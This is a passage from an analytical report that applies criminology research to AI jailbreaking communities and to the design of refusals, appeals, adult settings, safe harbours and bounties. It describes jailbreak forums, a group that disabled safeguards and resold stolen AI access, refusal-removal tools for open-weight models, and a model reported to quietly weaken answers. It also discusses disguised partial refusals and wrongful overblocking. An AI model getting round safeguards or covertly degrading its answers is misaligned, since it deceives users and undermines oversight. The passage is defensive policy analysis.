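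The 80% figure probably overstates how far people changed. Di Lizia and Shevchenko (2026), in *Can hate speech be banned online?*, point out that the earlier study included what people wrote in the banned forums. A person who used slurs only there would seem to have reformed once the forum closed. Di Lizia and Shevchenko studied a later ban, in June 2020, when Reddit closed around 2,000 forums at once, and counted only what former members wrote elsewhere on the site. Relative to other users, these former members wrote about 20% fewer slurs than before, even within the same discussions. The most active of them commented about 10% more often than before, and the researchers found no sign that anyone rebuilt the banned forums on Reddit.

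A 20% drop is still the opposite of what defiance theory would predict. If the bans had made former members prouder of their views, they should have used more slurs in the forums still open to them. However, an average can hide a minority who reacted differently. *The Great Ban* (Cima, Trujillo and colleagues, 2024) found that most of the users who stayed after the 2020 bans became slightly less toxic, but about 5% became much more so. Defiance theory is about people like that 5%, though some of them might have changed anyway, since people's language varies from month to month.

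These studies also provide little information about the people who left Reddit. According to the BBC's *Reddit troll ban helped cut hateful speech*, the 2017 study's researchers thought the ban had made the trolls "someone else's problem" and had probably not made the internet any less hateful.

*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) did follow people after they left Reddit. It studied r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, and r/Incels, a forum for men who blamed women and their own looks for their failure to find a partner. Both communities set up their own websites after Reddit acted against them. The study compared the 120 days before each move with the 120 days after, and matched some users by name between Reddit and the new sites.

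Both communities shrank. The Trump community lost about 55% of its daily posts and 65% of its active users, and the incel community lost about 73% of its posts. Both attracted fewer newcomers. The average number of posts per remaining user rose, but only because the most active people were the most likely to move. Users matched across the move posted less than they had on Reddit.

The best evidence for hardening in any of these studies is the language of matched users of the Trump site. Their proportion of toxic posts rose by about 32%, their use of words such as "we" by 20%, and their use of words such as "they" by 8%. The departure of casual members can't explain the change, since these are the same people. The matched incels showed no significant change in toxicity or pronouns, although their language became somewhat more hostile.

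Even for the Trump community, a stronger identity is only one possible explanation. Reddit's moderators were no longer there to remove toxic posts, so people may have written what they already thought. Members had also just built a website together, which could by itself have led them to say "we" more often, and this increase faded over the following months.

Whether such a ban does more good than harm depends on which harms one counts. In the Trump community as a whole, the toxic share of posts about its favourite targets rose by about 42% just after the move. If the toxic share of all its posts rose by as much, a 55% fall in posting would still leave about 36% fewer toxic posts a day. Someone worried about what the public reads would call that a success, but someone worried about violence by a few members might not, because the harm done by one angrier person could outweigh the benefit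 of thousands fewer posts.

Jailbreak communities have the same problem, but worse, because one person can write a prompt that everyone uses. If a ban scattered 200,000 readers but made a few dozen persistent authors more determined, it might lead to more new jailbreaks, each seen by fewer people. A smaller audience would be a real gain when a jailbreak helps people make fake nude images of their classmates, but the authors matter more than the size of the audience when a jailbreak could help a single skilled person make a weapon.

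Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that because growth stalls after a ban, a platform that is going to close a community should do so early, while the community has fewer members to take elsewhere.

### Police action against attack services

Reddit bans punish people for what they say, whereas police action against "booters" concerns young people misusing a technical service, which is closer to jailbreaking in some respects. A booter is a website that, for as little as a few dollars a month, floods a chosen target with traffic until it goes offline. Customers often use booters to knock opponents out of online games, and many have wrongly believed this is legal.

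*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) used several years of attack records to identify five periods when weekly attacks fell well below the usual trend. Each followed a police action, a court case or a forum closure.

| Event | Change in attacks worldwide | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its section for booters, October 2016 | −30% | 13 weeks |
| Sentencing over the vDOS booter, December 2017 | −24% | 3 weeks |
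| Police seize the Webstresser booter, April 2018 | −21% | 3 weeks |
| Sentencing over the Mirai attack software and other actions, October 2018 | −40% | 8 weeks |
| The FBI seizes 15 booter domains, December 2018 | −32% | 10 weeks |

The researchers found the drops first and then looked for events to explain them, so some of the matches could be coincidences. Other well-publicized sentences had no visible effect. Still, the table supports deterrence, or at least disruption, more than defiance. The nearest parallel to Reddit's ban is the closure on HackForums, a large forum that shut down a section where people advertised and discussed the services. A replacement forum gathered almost 800 members before closing in 2018, and its successors attracted few people.

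In one exception, attacks on targets in the Netherlands rose by 146% for about four weeks after Dutch police led the operation against Webstresser. Collier and colleagues presume that these were reprisals. That is a guess about the attackers' motives, but the timing and the choice of country support it. Attacks worldwide fell over much the same period, so a few people may have retaliated while many others stopped.

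Police have since tried larger operations. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) studied one that seized 49 domains in December 2022 and another 13 in May 2023, while British police ran fake booters to make customers distrust the real ones. The first wave cut attacks worldwide by 20% to 40% for at most about six weeks. The second had little effect. Just over half of the booters in the first wave came back, typically within a day. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp and colleagues, 2019) found that a booter seized in an earlier crackdown had reappeared at an address registered six months before the seizure, so its operator had evidently planned for it.

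The booters that returned after the first wave of takedowns drew 80–90% fewer visitors than before. Their remaining customers seemed more committed, since visits recovered within two weeks of the second wave. This may be because casual customers had left, rather than because anyone had become more committed. Vu and colleagues suggest that takedowns mostly drive out people with weak ties to the market.

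Attitudes on HackForums also changed. Five years earlier, people there had talked mainly about how incompetent British police were. Now some discussed the fear of arrest, and far fewer claimed that booters were legal. Some also warned others not to mention such attacks at all, which could mean that people were giving up or hiding better.

Jailbreaks would probably recover from a takedown faster than booters. Police can disrupt a booter by going after the servers, web address or payment system it needs. A jailbreak is a piece of text, so a reader who has saved a copy still has it after the forum closes.

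### Trials with young offenders

Researchers who study bans and takedowns have to guess what would have happened without them, a problem that randomized trials with young offenders avoid. *Formal System Processing of Juveniles* (Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and Guckenburg, 2010) reviewed 29 such trials with 7,304 participants. Young people were randomly assigned either to formal processing by the juvenile justice system or to an alternative, which could be a warning, being sent home, or a programme such as family counselling.

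Formal processing did not reduce crime and may have increased it. At the longest follow-up, about a year on average, a larger proportion of the formally processed group had reoffended than of those the system had left alone, a difference of 0.15 standard deviations. Roughly, if 40% of those left alone reoffended, about 47% of the formally processed group would. The difference was statistically significant at the longest follow-up but not at the first, and results varied widely between trials.

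These trials are the best causal evidence that punishment can backfire, but weaker evidence for labelling. The harm was much larger in trials that compared processing with a programme than in trials that compared it with doing nothing. If the label alone caused the harm, sending people home should have helped about as much as a programme, so some of the benefit probably came from counselling and other services. Most of the trials also relied on official records, and police may watch known offenders more closely and catch more of what they do. Only five trials had usable self-reports from young people, and these also suggested harm, but not conclusively.

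The trials did not measure identity, and a 14-year-old in a courtroom is in a very different position from an adult who loses a chatbot account. The trials are more relevant to what should happen when police or schools catch a teenager misusing AI in a minor way, where a serious conversation may do more good than a formal charge.

### Acts and communities

A platform can act firmly against something harmful without treating everyone around it as an enemy. Reddit did this when it removed the photograph of the woman in the sari and the fake picture, but closing the whole forum also punished people who had come for limericks.

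Within a few weeks, X issued both a rule against jailbreaking and a warning against a harmful act. Its January terms prohibit jailbreaking by name, so someone probing Grok for a weakness and someone using it to undress a classmate in a photo could break the same clause. Pixel Envy's *The Telegram Group Jailbreaking Grok* quotes X's warning that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. A hobbyist could agree with that warning because it targets the harmful act rather than jailbreaking itself. Pixel Envy doubted that X moderated its site well enough to carry out the threat, and deterrence depends heavily on the chance of getting caught.

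Sometimes the community itself is the problem. *The Aftermath of Disbanding an Online Hateful Community* (Saleem and Ruths, 2018) reports that the policy under which Reddit banned forums in 2015 applied to those whose members used them to harass people "when moderators don't take action". This test is sensible because it depends on what members do and whether anybody in charge tries to stop them. A forum that exists to make sexual images of real women would clearly fail it. It is harder to say whether r/ChatGPTJailbreak would have failed, since the public evidence is largely one thread.

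The risk of hardening is a poor reason to go easy on people who make such images. The women in the pictures deserve protection regardless of how the offender feels about it afterwards. These offenders may also be easier to deter than people with a cause, since some on 4chan were already worried about arrest. Sellers are similar because they want money, and a seizure can stop their sales even if it changes nobody's mind. Of the 48 booters in the first wave that Vu and colleagues studied, 23 never came back.

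Punishing only the jailbreakers who do serious harm may also help companies deal with the rest. If companies call all jailbreakers criminals, hobbyists have less reason to keep their distance from actual criminals or to report what they find, even when a company offers a bounty. No study has tested this on jailbreakers, but it follows from Sherman's conditions, because hobbyists who see that a company punishes only serious harm are less likely to think it unfair or feel rejected by it.

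Microsoft's lawsuit against a group it calls Storm-2139 is a good example of precise targeting. Microsoft sued in federal court in Virginia in December 2024, alleging that the group had used customers' exposed login details to get into AI services, disabled safeguards, and resold the access with instructions for making harmful content, including sexual images of celebrities. The court let Microsoft seize a website central to the business, and in February 2025 the company named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. The case concerned stolen access and its resale, so it did not threaten hobbyists using their own accounts.

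In *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), Microsoft also described how people in the group's online channels reacted to its lawsuit. Some posted personal details of the company's lawyers, which looks like defiance. Others wrote to those lawyers and blamed fellow members. Microsoft had an interest in presenting the lawsuit as a success, but if its account is right, the threat of punishment divided these people at least as much as it united them.

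## What follows for the design of safeguards?

Bans, lawsuits and police raids come after somebody has broken a rule, but companies also control what people see just before they break one, such as how a refusal is worded and whether users can contest it. Criminologists use the term situational crime prevention for changing the setting in which people offend rather than their characters, as a shop does when it moves expensive razors behind the counter.

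### Removing excuses

The first lists of situational techniques aimed to make crime harder, riskier or less rewarding. In *Situational Crime Prevention*, Clarke (1997) explains that he and the criminologist Ross Homel added a fourth aim, removing excuses, because researchers had begun to apply the approach to tax evasion, drunk driving and theft from employers. Otherwise respectable people commit these offenses when everyday life presents the chance. Clarke cites Sykes and Matza's theory, and thinks excuses such as "I was just borrowing it" may matter especially to such people. Most jailbreakers probably resemble them more than they resemble burglars.

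Clarke insists that situational measures must reach people as they decide whether to offend. A sign reading "Shoplifting is stealing" counts if it hangs in a shop with a theft problem, but on a school noticeboard it is an attempt to improve pupils' characters, which is a different and slower project. By this standard, the wording of a refusal is a situational measure, but a company's essay on responsible AI is not.

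*Twenty Five Techniques of Situational Prevention*, a later version of the list, gives five ways to remove excuses. Each has a rough equivalent in an AI product.

| Technique | Example outside AI | Possible choice in an AI product | Justification it weakens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set rules | Harassment codes | Narrow, published limits on what the model will do | The company is a censor |
| Post instructions | "No Parking" signs | Refusals that give a reason and offer lawful help | Nobody told me what was wrong |
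| Alert conscience | Roadside speed displays | A reminder of the person in an uploaded photograph | There is no victim |
| Assist compliance | Public lavatories | Adult settings, professional access, appeals, reporting channels | There was no other way |
| Control drugs and alcohol | Breathalyzers in pubs | A model that does not cheer on a harmful plan | It's only a bit of fun |

The comparison with alcohol has some basis, because Clarke's 1997 version of that technique covered anything that loosens inhibitions, including propaganda. In NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, counterterrorism researcher Samuel Hunter worries about models that respond to a plan to build a bomb by calling it a great idea. A company can train its model not to respond so enthusiastically without making it refuse more requests.

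The evidence for removing excuses is weaker than the evidence for locks and screens. Clarke describes a Manhattan restaurant where 65 people missed Thanksgiving reservations one year, and none did in the next two, after it began asking for credit card numbers. But the restaurant could charge people who stayed away, so the rule created a financial penalty as well as removing an excuse. Australian shops cut refund fraud by requiring receipts, but this also made the fraud harder to commit, so neither case shows the effect of removing an excuse alone.

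The psychologist Richard Wortley thought Clarke's approach paid too little attention to how a situation can create the wish to offend. He argued that situations can make an act seem permissible, or provoke it through frustration, and that conspicuous controls may therefore backfire. Cornish and Clarke (2003) describe this criticism and reply to it in *Opportunities, Precipitators and Criminal Decisions*. They accept that some controls backfire, but doubt that situations supply the motive for most crimes. Wortley's view seems to fit jailbreakers like the novelist who wants a gory scene and has no wish to evade anything until the chatbot refuses. It seems to fit less well when someone wants malware, because that person had a motive before using the chatbot.

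### Narrower refusals

The most direct answer to the charge of censorship is to refuse fewer harmless requests. If a filter blocked only help with weapons and a few comparable things, people who bypassed it could no longer say they had wanted something harmless, such as a limerick. Other users would also find that excuse less convincing, which matters if newcomers learn their justifications from a forum.

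The workplace survey by Vance and colleagues gives some indirect support, since employees' moral beliefs mattered more than the excuses they accepted. A company may therefore gain more by setting rules that users find reasonable than by arguing with their excuses for breaking unreasonable ones. But nobody seems to have measured whether narrower filters reduce jailbreaking, so this is a guess.

A looser filter may also let more harmful requests through. That risk is tolerable for dark fiction, but in biology it may be right to keep blocking some harmless requests and accept the resentment this causes.

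### How to turn a request down

The wording of a model's refusal can make it more or less irritating. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 480 American adults recruited online. Each participant used four simulated chatbots and rated eight responses, for 3,840 ratings in total. The requests sounded neutral, but participants also received a motive to imagine. For example, a participant asking for classic jokes might imagine being a humorist compiling a coffee-table book, or someone who planned to rework the jokes to offend people.

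The researchers compared five kinds of response:

- a flat refusal, such as "I can't answer that"
- a refusal with a reason
- a refusal that offered related help
- a vague or incomplete answer that never said it was withholding anything, which they called partial compliance
- a full answer

Participants liked full answers best and flat refusals least. Partial compliance came second, lowering ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction less than half as much as a flat refusal did. Responses that gave reasons or offered related help ranked between partial compliance and flat refusal, and giving reasons did slightly better, especially on transparency. The motive participants were asked to imagine made almost no difference overall. Ratings depended most on whether the response matched participants' expectations.

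Zheng and colleagues recommend partial compliance, but their version could create a new grievance. The model gives a deliberately vague answer and doesn't say that it has declined. Participants still rated this as more transparent than a flat refusal, which suggests that the vagueness hid the refusal from them. In real use people compare notes, and developers were furious in June 2026 when they learned that Claude Fable 5 would quietly weaken some answers. A model could instead give the general information and say what it has left out. Users would probably like that less than the disguised version, but they would have no reason to complain of deception.

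User satisfaction is also a poor measure of a safeguard. Participants preferred full answers even when they imagined having a malicious purpose, and refusals annoyed them more in that case than when they imagined a harmless one. A company that maximized their satisfaction would help the person planning to offend people. It makes more sense to decide first what the model should withhold, and then look for the least irritating way to withhold it.

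Explaining refusals seems to help only if they are rare. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, had 599 people rate 18 responses each from a system that never refused, refused occasionally or refused often. Some of the people who were refused also saw a reason. The reasons made people more satisfied with occasional refusals but not with frequent ones. The system refused for lack of reliable information, not for safety, and people may react differently when the reason implies that they are dangerous. If the pattern carries over to safety refusals, a polite explanation would help a novelist who is refused once a month, but would do little for a biologist who is refused all day and needs a narrower filter.

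In the same experiment, participants were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, although they recognized that the false answers were less accurate. When a system refused some questions, they rated its other answers as no more accurate than those of a system that never refused. A company therefore can't count on users to see a refusal as a sign of care.

The reason for a refusal also has to be one the user could accept. In *Beyond Compliance* (2026), which explored how an AI might help creative writers by refusing them, one participant asked for "a reasonable reason so that it's more acceptable". A novelist may accept that a model won't give a real recipe for poison and still want the poisoning scene. If the model offers to write the scene without the recipe, she gets what she wanted and has little left to justify. Lecturing her on the dangers of poison treats her as a suspect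 and gives her something to condemn.

Attackers can learn what to change from a precise explanation of why a filter blocked their request. This hardly matters for erotica or insults, but in biology and computer security, a company may have to name only the general subject that triggered the filter.

None of these experiments measured evasion. Zheng and colleagues asked participants how willing they would be to use the system again, and Nahar and colleagues asked about satisfaction and accuracy, but neither counted how many people would try to get round a refusal if given the chance. Less frustrated people may be less inclined to jailbreak, but they may also stay longer, enjoy themselves more and test more limits.

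### Adult settings and professional access

Clarke tells a story in which the nineteenth-century Italian criminologist Cesare Lombroso suggested locking up people who urinated in the street, and his pupil Enrico Ferri suggested building public urinals. An adult setting on a chatbot follows Ferri's approach. Adults who can turn on violent or erotic fiction can get it without breaking a rule, and they have little reason left to complain that the company treats them like children.

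An adult setting keeps children out only if its age check works, and several of the Australian children whom Nansen and colleagues interviewed described getting past such checks easily. Stricter checks usually require a face scan or an identity document, which people have good reason not to hand over. In October 2025, Discord said that a breach at a supplier that reviewed age appeals might have exposed the identity documents of about 70,000 users. Someone who wants a racy story may reasonably prefer a jailbreak to having the story permanently linked to their passport. A company could reduce this problem by using an outside service that confirms only that the user is an adult.

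Verified access for professionals answers the plea of necessity. The chemistry professor whom Pliny helped could say that he had no lawful way to do harmless work with Claude, which would have been untrue if a verification scheme had admitted him. Under Anthropic's scheme for its less restricted Mythos models, people who have no organization to apply through can still use this excuse. Admitting individuals would take more staff and let in more impostors. A company could give individual applicants narrow permission at first, such as to ask about laboratory results but not about growing viruses, and widen it as they build a record.

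Verification also makes some accounts more attractive to thieves. The group that Microsoft sued used other customers' login details to get into AI services, and a login that unlocks a less restricted model would be more valuable to such a group. Professional access therefore still needs monitoring, which some professionals will resent.

### A way to appeal

A user who can appeal a refusal has less excuse for evading it. Appeals might also reduce the defiance that Sherman described, since even users who lose may be less bitter if a person has considered their case and explained the decision.

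The difficulty with appeals is their number. In the earlier example of a million requests, a filter blocked 9,999 harmless requests and 95 harmful ones. Suppose a tenth of the users with harmless requests appeal, along with all 95 users with harmful ones, who have more to gain. At five minutes each, these roughly 1,095 appeals would take 91 hours to review. A service with a billion requests a day would need more than 11,000 full-time reviewers. If the reviewers were right 90% of the time, they would allow about 900 harmless requests and nine or ten harmful ones.

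Human review of every refusal is therefore unrealistic, and in biology it could be dangerous. It is much more practical for closed accounts, which are rarer and matter more to the user. For single refusals, a company could let users mark a block as mistaken, have staff study a sample, and publish what it changed as a result. Users would not get an answer that day, but they would see that complaining can achieve something, provided the company does change its filters. If it doesn't, the complaint button gives them another reason for contempt.

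### The person in the photograph

When a user uploads a picture of a real woman and asks a model to undress her, the model should refuse, whatever the user says about consent. Only reminding the user that she is a person would be far too weak, especially for people like the 4chan users who made fake nudes of women they knew.

A reminder might help with requests that are harmless if the person pictured agrees and cruel if not, such as putting a colleague in a mugshot or making a classmate look fat. If the user hasn't thought about that person, a short question at the right moment, such as whether the person would mind, prompts the user to do so. It can't help with users who have thought about the person and don't care.

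No study appears to have tested such a prompt on people making images, and the research on similar reminders is discouraging. The list of 25 techniques includes signatures on customs declarations as a way to alert conscience. In 2012 Lisa Shu and colleagues reported that people were more honest if they signed a form before filling it in rather than after. The researchers later failed to replicate the result, and the journal retracted the paper in 2021 after evidence emerged that some of its data were fabricated.

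A badly designed prompt could even give users an excuse, since someone who ticks a box marked "I have permission" can tell himself, and later a headmaster, that he followed the procedure. If it appeared on every edit, people who edit pictures of themselves all day would also learn to click without reading. The prompt should therefore appear only when a request would demean a recognizable person, and answering it should never unlock anything the model would otherwise refuse.

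### Turning jailbreakers into testers

Hobbyists who call their jailbreaks a public service have a better case if they have no safe way to report them. Longpre and colleagues argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that companies' terms and enforcement discouraged honest research, because researchers feared losing their accounts or being sued. They proposed a legal safe harbour, in which companies promise not to sue people who test models in good faith, and a technical safe harbour, which would protect those people's accounts. X's blanket rule against jailbreaking shows the need for such protections, because it makes no exception for good-faith testing.

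*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) calls for standard forms for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes that cover a broad range of flaws and protect the people who report them, and a way to pass reports to everyone affected. Sharing reports is especially useful for jailbreaks, because one that works on one company's model may also work on its competitors' models. A hobbyist who can warn all of these companies through one form has less reason to warn them publicly.

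A safe harbour is open to abuse, because anyone caught misusing a model could claim to be doing research. Companies can limit this by basing protection on conduct instead of declared intentions. For example, they could protect testers who report promptly, stop once they have shown the flaw, and leave other people's data and photographs alone. Someone who sells the method or uses it on a classmate's picture would get no protection, even if they claimed to be a researcher.

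Several companies also pay for jailbreaks, but their conditions can deter the people they most want to attract. In July 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of the biology safeguards on its ChatGPT agent. Only approved applicants could take part, and they had to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering their prompts and findings. These conditions are a sensible precaution with biological weapons, but they require hobbyists to give up public credit, which many of them value, and any right to warn people if the company does nothing.

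Pliny's quarrel with Anthropic shows how such conditions can lead someone to reject an offer. Pliny walked away from the company's jailbreaking challenge because Anthropic would not release the data, and a larger prize did not resolve the dispute. The programme notes for the Latent Space interview also list "goalpost moving" and failures of the system that judged the answers. They describe Pliny's group, BT6, as refusing work if the data must stay closed, though John V allowed for exceptions in the interview. This is only Pliny's side. Still, money was a poor answer to a complaint about who owned the contributors' work. People who say they serve the public may see a prize without the data as payment for changing sides.

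Anthropic had reasons to keep the data private, since it would have contained working attacks on safeguards against weapons. Although the conditions lost the company a famous participant in Pliny, the challenge still produced the information it wanted. Anthropic reported that four people eventually passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and that it paid them $55,000 in total. Losing Pliny matters more if the aim is also to draw influential jailbreakers away from publishing, because Pliny's example reaches tens of thousands of people.

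A company could offer better terms without publishing live attacks. It could say in advance who will own the prompts, release the failed attempts, and let participants describe their methods once it has fixed the flaw or a deadline has passed. Anthropic already gives some outsiders such rights. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture now work inside the company. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), the company cannot veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have more limited rights to publish.

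Nobody seems to have measured whether bounties reduce the number of jailbreaks posted. Bounties might even increase it by attracting newcomers who keep jailbreaking after the bounty ends. The software crackers Goode and Cruise studied cared most about the challenge, so a hard puzzle and public credit may attract skilled people as much as money does.

### Where goodwill runs out

All these measures rely on people having some respect for the rule or the company. Even if they won over 99% of a large forum, some members would remain unconvinced, and one capable person is enough to build a biological weapon. Safeguards against mass harm have to hold against people who feel no guilt, want no professional access and would never file an appeal. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether someone can use an AI system to build a biological weapon depends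 on its developers' safeguards and how they test them.

Determined users can also leave chatbot services and run altered models themselves. According to NPR, in May 2026 the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 open-weight models altered with one popular method for removing refusals, up from about 600 in 2024. The work once required an expert, but software can now do it in minutes on a cheap laptop. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops one such program, told NPR that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable, and that keeping unrestricted models for the powerful would "lock in power structures forever". His arguments closely resemble Pliny's, but chatbot companies' terms don't restrict someone who alters a model on their own computer.

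This exit is mostly a good thing when an adult wants erotica, because they can get the story without deceiving anyone or publishing a method that unlocks a stronger model. But it also gives someone planning an attack a loophole that no chatbot company can close. NPR describes early research in which developers removed material about biological weapons from the training data, so that a model can provide less of it once its refusals are gone. This filtering could also make the model less useful to honest biologists.

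Safeguards on the leading models may still be useful. Clarke reports that when crime prevention blocks one opportunity, researchers generally find that offenders shift to others less than critics expect. That finding comes mostly from crimes such as burglary and car theft, though, and switching models is much easier than switching from stealing cars to burgling houses. Switching may also mean using a less capable model. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) put the best open-weight model about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Epoch AI estimated in October that the gap in cybersecurity was six to seven months. A safeguard on a leading model can therefore delay some misuse, and defenders can use that time to fix the flaws the model finds.

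A company can also decline to release a model until its safeguards are ready. In late November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. Johnson quotes him as saying that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Amodei separately announced a delay of at least six weeks in training the company's next model.

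The pause doesn't depend on anyone's goodwill, because users can't jailbreak a model they can't reach. It also makes the company bear part of the burden of its caution through lost sales, whereas a hasty release with very broad filters would have shifted more of that burden to users through wrongful refusals. Users still have to wait, and some will see the delay as more paternalism or more marketing. Much depends on what Anthropic means by improvement. If the new classifiers catch more dangerous requests only by blocking more harmless ones, users will have new and justified complaints about the next model.

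## Which public messages persuade, and which provoke?

Companies, platforms and governments also use press releases, forum rules and advice to schools to reach people who haven't just been refused by a chatbot. Nobody appears to have tested how such messages affect jailbreaking, but researchers have tested messages about film piracy, office passwords and attacks on websites. Their findings suggest what to avoid more clearly than what to say.

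### Why anti-piracy campaigns became jokes

In the 2000s, cinemas and DVDs around the world showed a video that compared downloading a film to stealing a handbag, a television and a car. People mostly remember it for the parodies. TorrentFreak's *You Wouldn’t Steal Research Shows Why Many Anti-Piracy Messages Fail* (2022) summarizes an explanation by researchers Gilles Grolleau and Luc Meunier, who think weak arguments dilute strong ones. Downloading a film is somewhat like stealing a DVD from a shop, and that comparison might trouble a viewer, but the viewer can laugh at the comparison to stealing a car instead.

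Grolleau and Meunier also criticize campaigns that replace victims with statistics. A British campaign said that creative industries contribute about £10 million an hour to the economy, which gives viewers nobody to feel sorry for. An Indian campaign did show people, but they were film stars worth between $22 million and $400 million, in a country where the average annual income was under $2,000. A pirate could conclude that he was robbing the rich, so the campaign may have given him a denial of the victim.

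They also consider it a mistake to announce how many people pirate, because this gives the audience the impression that everyone does it. An AI company would make the same mistake if it publicized Grosse and Ebert's figure for how many chatbot users have tried to get around a refusal.

All this is plausible, though Masson points out in *The Era of Digital Pirates and Why Anti-Piracy Ads Have Failed* that Grolleau and Meunier offer reasons why the campaigns may have failed but present no new data.

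### Threatening film pirates

The University of Portsmouth's *Digital piracy research reveals surprising gender differences* (2024) reports an experiment by Kate Whitman and colleagues with 962 British adults. Participants said how often they illegally watched films or television in a typical week. The researchers then randomly showed each participant one of three real messages or none, and asked how often they would watch illegally in future. The table gives the change from past piracy to intended piracy.

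| Message | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| A university's warning to students caught downloading, which mentions blocked computers and legal action | −52% | +18% |
| A crime charity's warning about computer viruses | −23% | +31% |
| An appeal to support creators by using legal sites | +15% | +16% |

The experiment measured only what people said they would do a few minutes after reading a message, although the university's press release says that men "typically increase their piracy behaviours by 18 per cent". The 18% is also less striking because men's intentions to pirate rose almost as much after the friendly appeal, which contained no threat.

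The comparison with participants who saw no message is better evidence of a backlash. The threatening messages raised intentions to pirate mainly among men who already approved of piracy, and the virus warning did so most clearly. Whitman and colleagues suspect that its precise figures, such as 3.395 million infected viewers, gave these men more to dispute, but this is a guess because the messages differed in several ways at once. In earlier experiments, Levin and colleagues (2007) found threats more effective than appeals to conscience, while de Corte and Van Kenhove (2017) found the opposite.

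AI companies should still take the result seriously, since most of the hobbyists researchers have interviewed are men who approve of jailbreaking. But a man who says he will pirate more may only be expressing annoyance. Jenkins, Durcikova and Nunamaker note in *Mitigating the Security Intention-Behavior Gap* that even people who strongly intend to follow security rules often fail to do so, and intentions to break rules may predict what people do no better.

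### What people did after a warning

Threats look more effective in some of the studies that recorded behaviour. In 2009 France introduced a law under which people who pirated films or music received two warnings and could then lose their internet connection. The economist Brett Danaher and colleagues compared iTunes sales there with sales in five other European countries and concluded that awareness of the law had raised French sales by 22–25%. A real penalty backed the warnings, though France eventually dropped it as too heavy-handed.

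A warning can also work on someone who is hesitating. NSCR's *Factsheet Situational Cybercrime Prevention* (2021) describes an experiment in which deterrent banners halved visits to a website offering "barely legal" pornography. But similar banners shown to intruders after they had broken into a computer did not reduce repeat break-ins, though some intruders were probably automated programs that cannot read a warning.

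The closest parallel to jailbreaking comes from the Netherlands, where police bought Google ads aimed at people searching for DDoS attacks, the floods of traffic that booters sell. Moneva, Leukfeldt and Klijnsoon (2022), in *Alerting Consciences to Reduce Cybercrime*, compared four versions of the ads over 14 weeks in 2021. Google displayed the ads 71,475 times, and people clicked them 4,457 times. These are the click rates for ads at the top of the results.

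| Headline | Approach | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
| DDoS ruins it for everyone | Friends who can't play | 9.3% |
| A DDoS attack is illegal | Criminal law | 7.6% |
| Do you want to DDoS a game? | Curiosity | 7.0% |
| Play fair; losers do DDoS | Gaming skill | 5.4% |

The appeal on behalf of friends did best on clicks, but clicks are an odd way to judge whether a warning worked. Someone frightened by the legal version might close the search page without clicking, and would then count as a failure. About 85% of those who did click left the police's information page immediately.

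Moneva and Leukfeldt (2023), in *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks*, then tested whether such advertisements reduced attacks. They compared recorded attacks during seven campaigns in six countries with attacks in similar countries that had no campaign. Five campaigns made no statistically significant difference. Attacks fell by 36% during Portugal's campaign and rose by 30% during one in the Netherlands. Neither result is strong evidence, because even if no campaign had any effect, seven tests would have about a 30% chance of producing at least one "significant" result. The study could also have missed an effect, because its data showed which country was attacked but not where the attacker lived.

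An earlier British advertising campaign seemed to halt the growth in attacks, but police were also visiting potential offenders at home at the time, and the visits may have mattered more than the advertisements. Whitman, commenting on a later study in Piracy Monitor's *Research*, said that legal threats do little "unless they are effectively followed through".

### Answering the excuse

If excuses help people break rules, messages that rebut those excuses might discourage rule-breaking. The information-systems researcher Jordan Barlow and colleagues tested this in 2013 with invented scenarios about workplace passwords. Messages that rebutted excuses reduced people's intention to break the rules about as much as messages about punishment did.

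Barlow, Warkentin and colleagues (2018), in *Don’t Even Think About It!*, tested messages on a panel of full-time employees. Participants read a message containing up to three kinds of statement, then a scenario, and said whether they would follow the policy. Explaining why the policy mattered helped a little, and saying that other employees would not break it had no effect. Answering an excuse for breaking it helped a good deal, and only this worked when the scenario itself had suggested an excuse. That is encouraging for anyone addressing a jailbreak forum, where members see excuses suggested all the time.

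Siponen, Puhakainen and Vance (2020), in *Can Individuals’ Neutralization Techniques Be Overcome?*, tried the idea at an energy company's branch in the United Arab Emirates. Eighty-seven of the branch's 98 employees attended a 90-minute session on passwords. All 87 learned the password policy and a method for making up strong passwords that are easy to remember. For 66 of them, the instructor also explained why common excuses for weak passwords were mistaken. The method also removed one excuse, since people who can make up a good password quickly can't say they had no time.

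Compared with the other 21, these employees became less inclined to accept five of the eight excuses and more inclined to use strong passwords. The five included denial of injury and condemnation of the condemners, both common among jailbreakers. But the training made no clear difference to their acceptance of entitlement, the claim that people should be free to choose any password they like. An AI company would most want to change this excuse, because it is the closest to the belief that adults should be free to ask a chatbot anything.

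The results are weaker evidence than readers might expect from a "field experiment". Employees picked the session that suited their schedules, so the two groups may have differed in ways the researchers did not measure. Nobody checked the passwords employees chose afterwards. The improvement seemed to have lasted after three weeks, but only 20 employees answered the follow-up survey, all from the group that received the extra training.

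Jailbreakers are also harder to persuade than employees. An employer can require staff to attend 90 minutes of training and has some claim on their loyalty, whereas a chatbot company gets a few seconds of attention from a customer who may dislike it. And some jailbreakers' excuses are true. A company can show an employee that a strong password takes little time, but if a filter does block a biologist's harmless work, the company can't persuade the biologist otherwise and would have to improve the filter.

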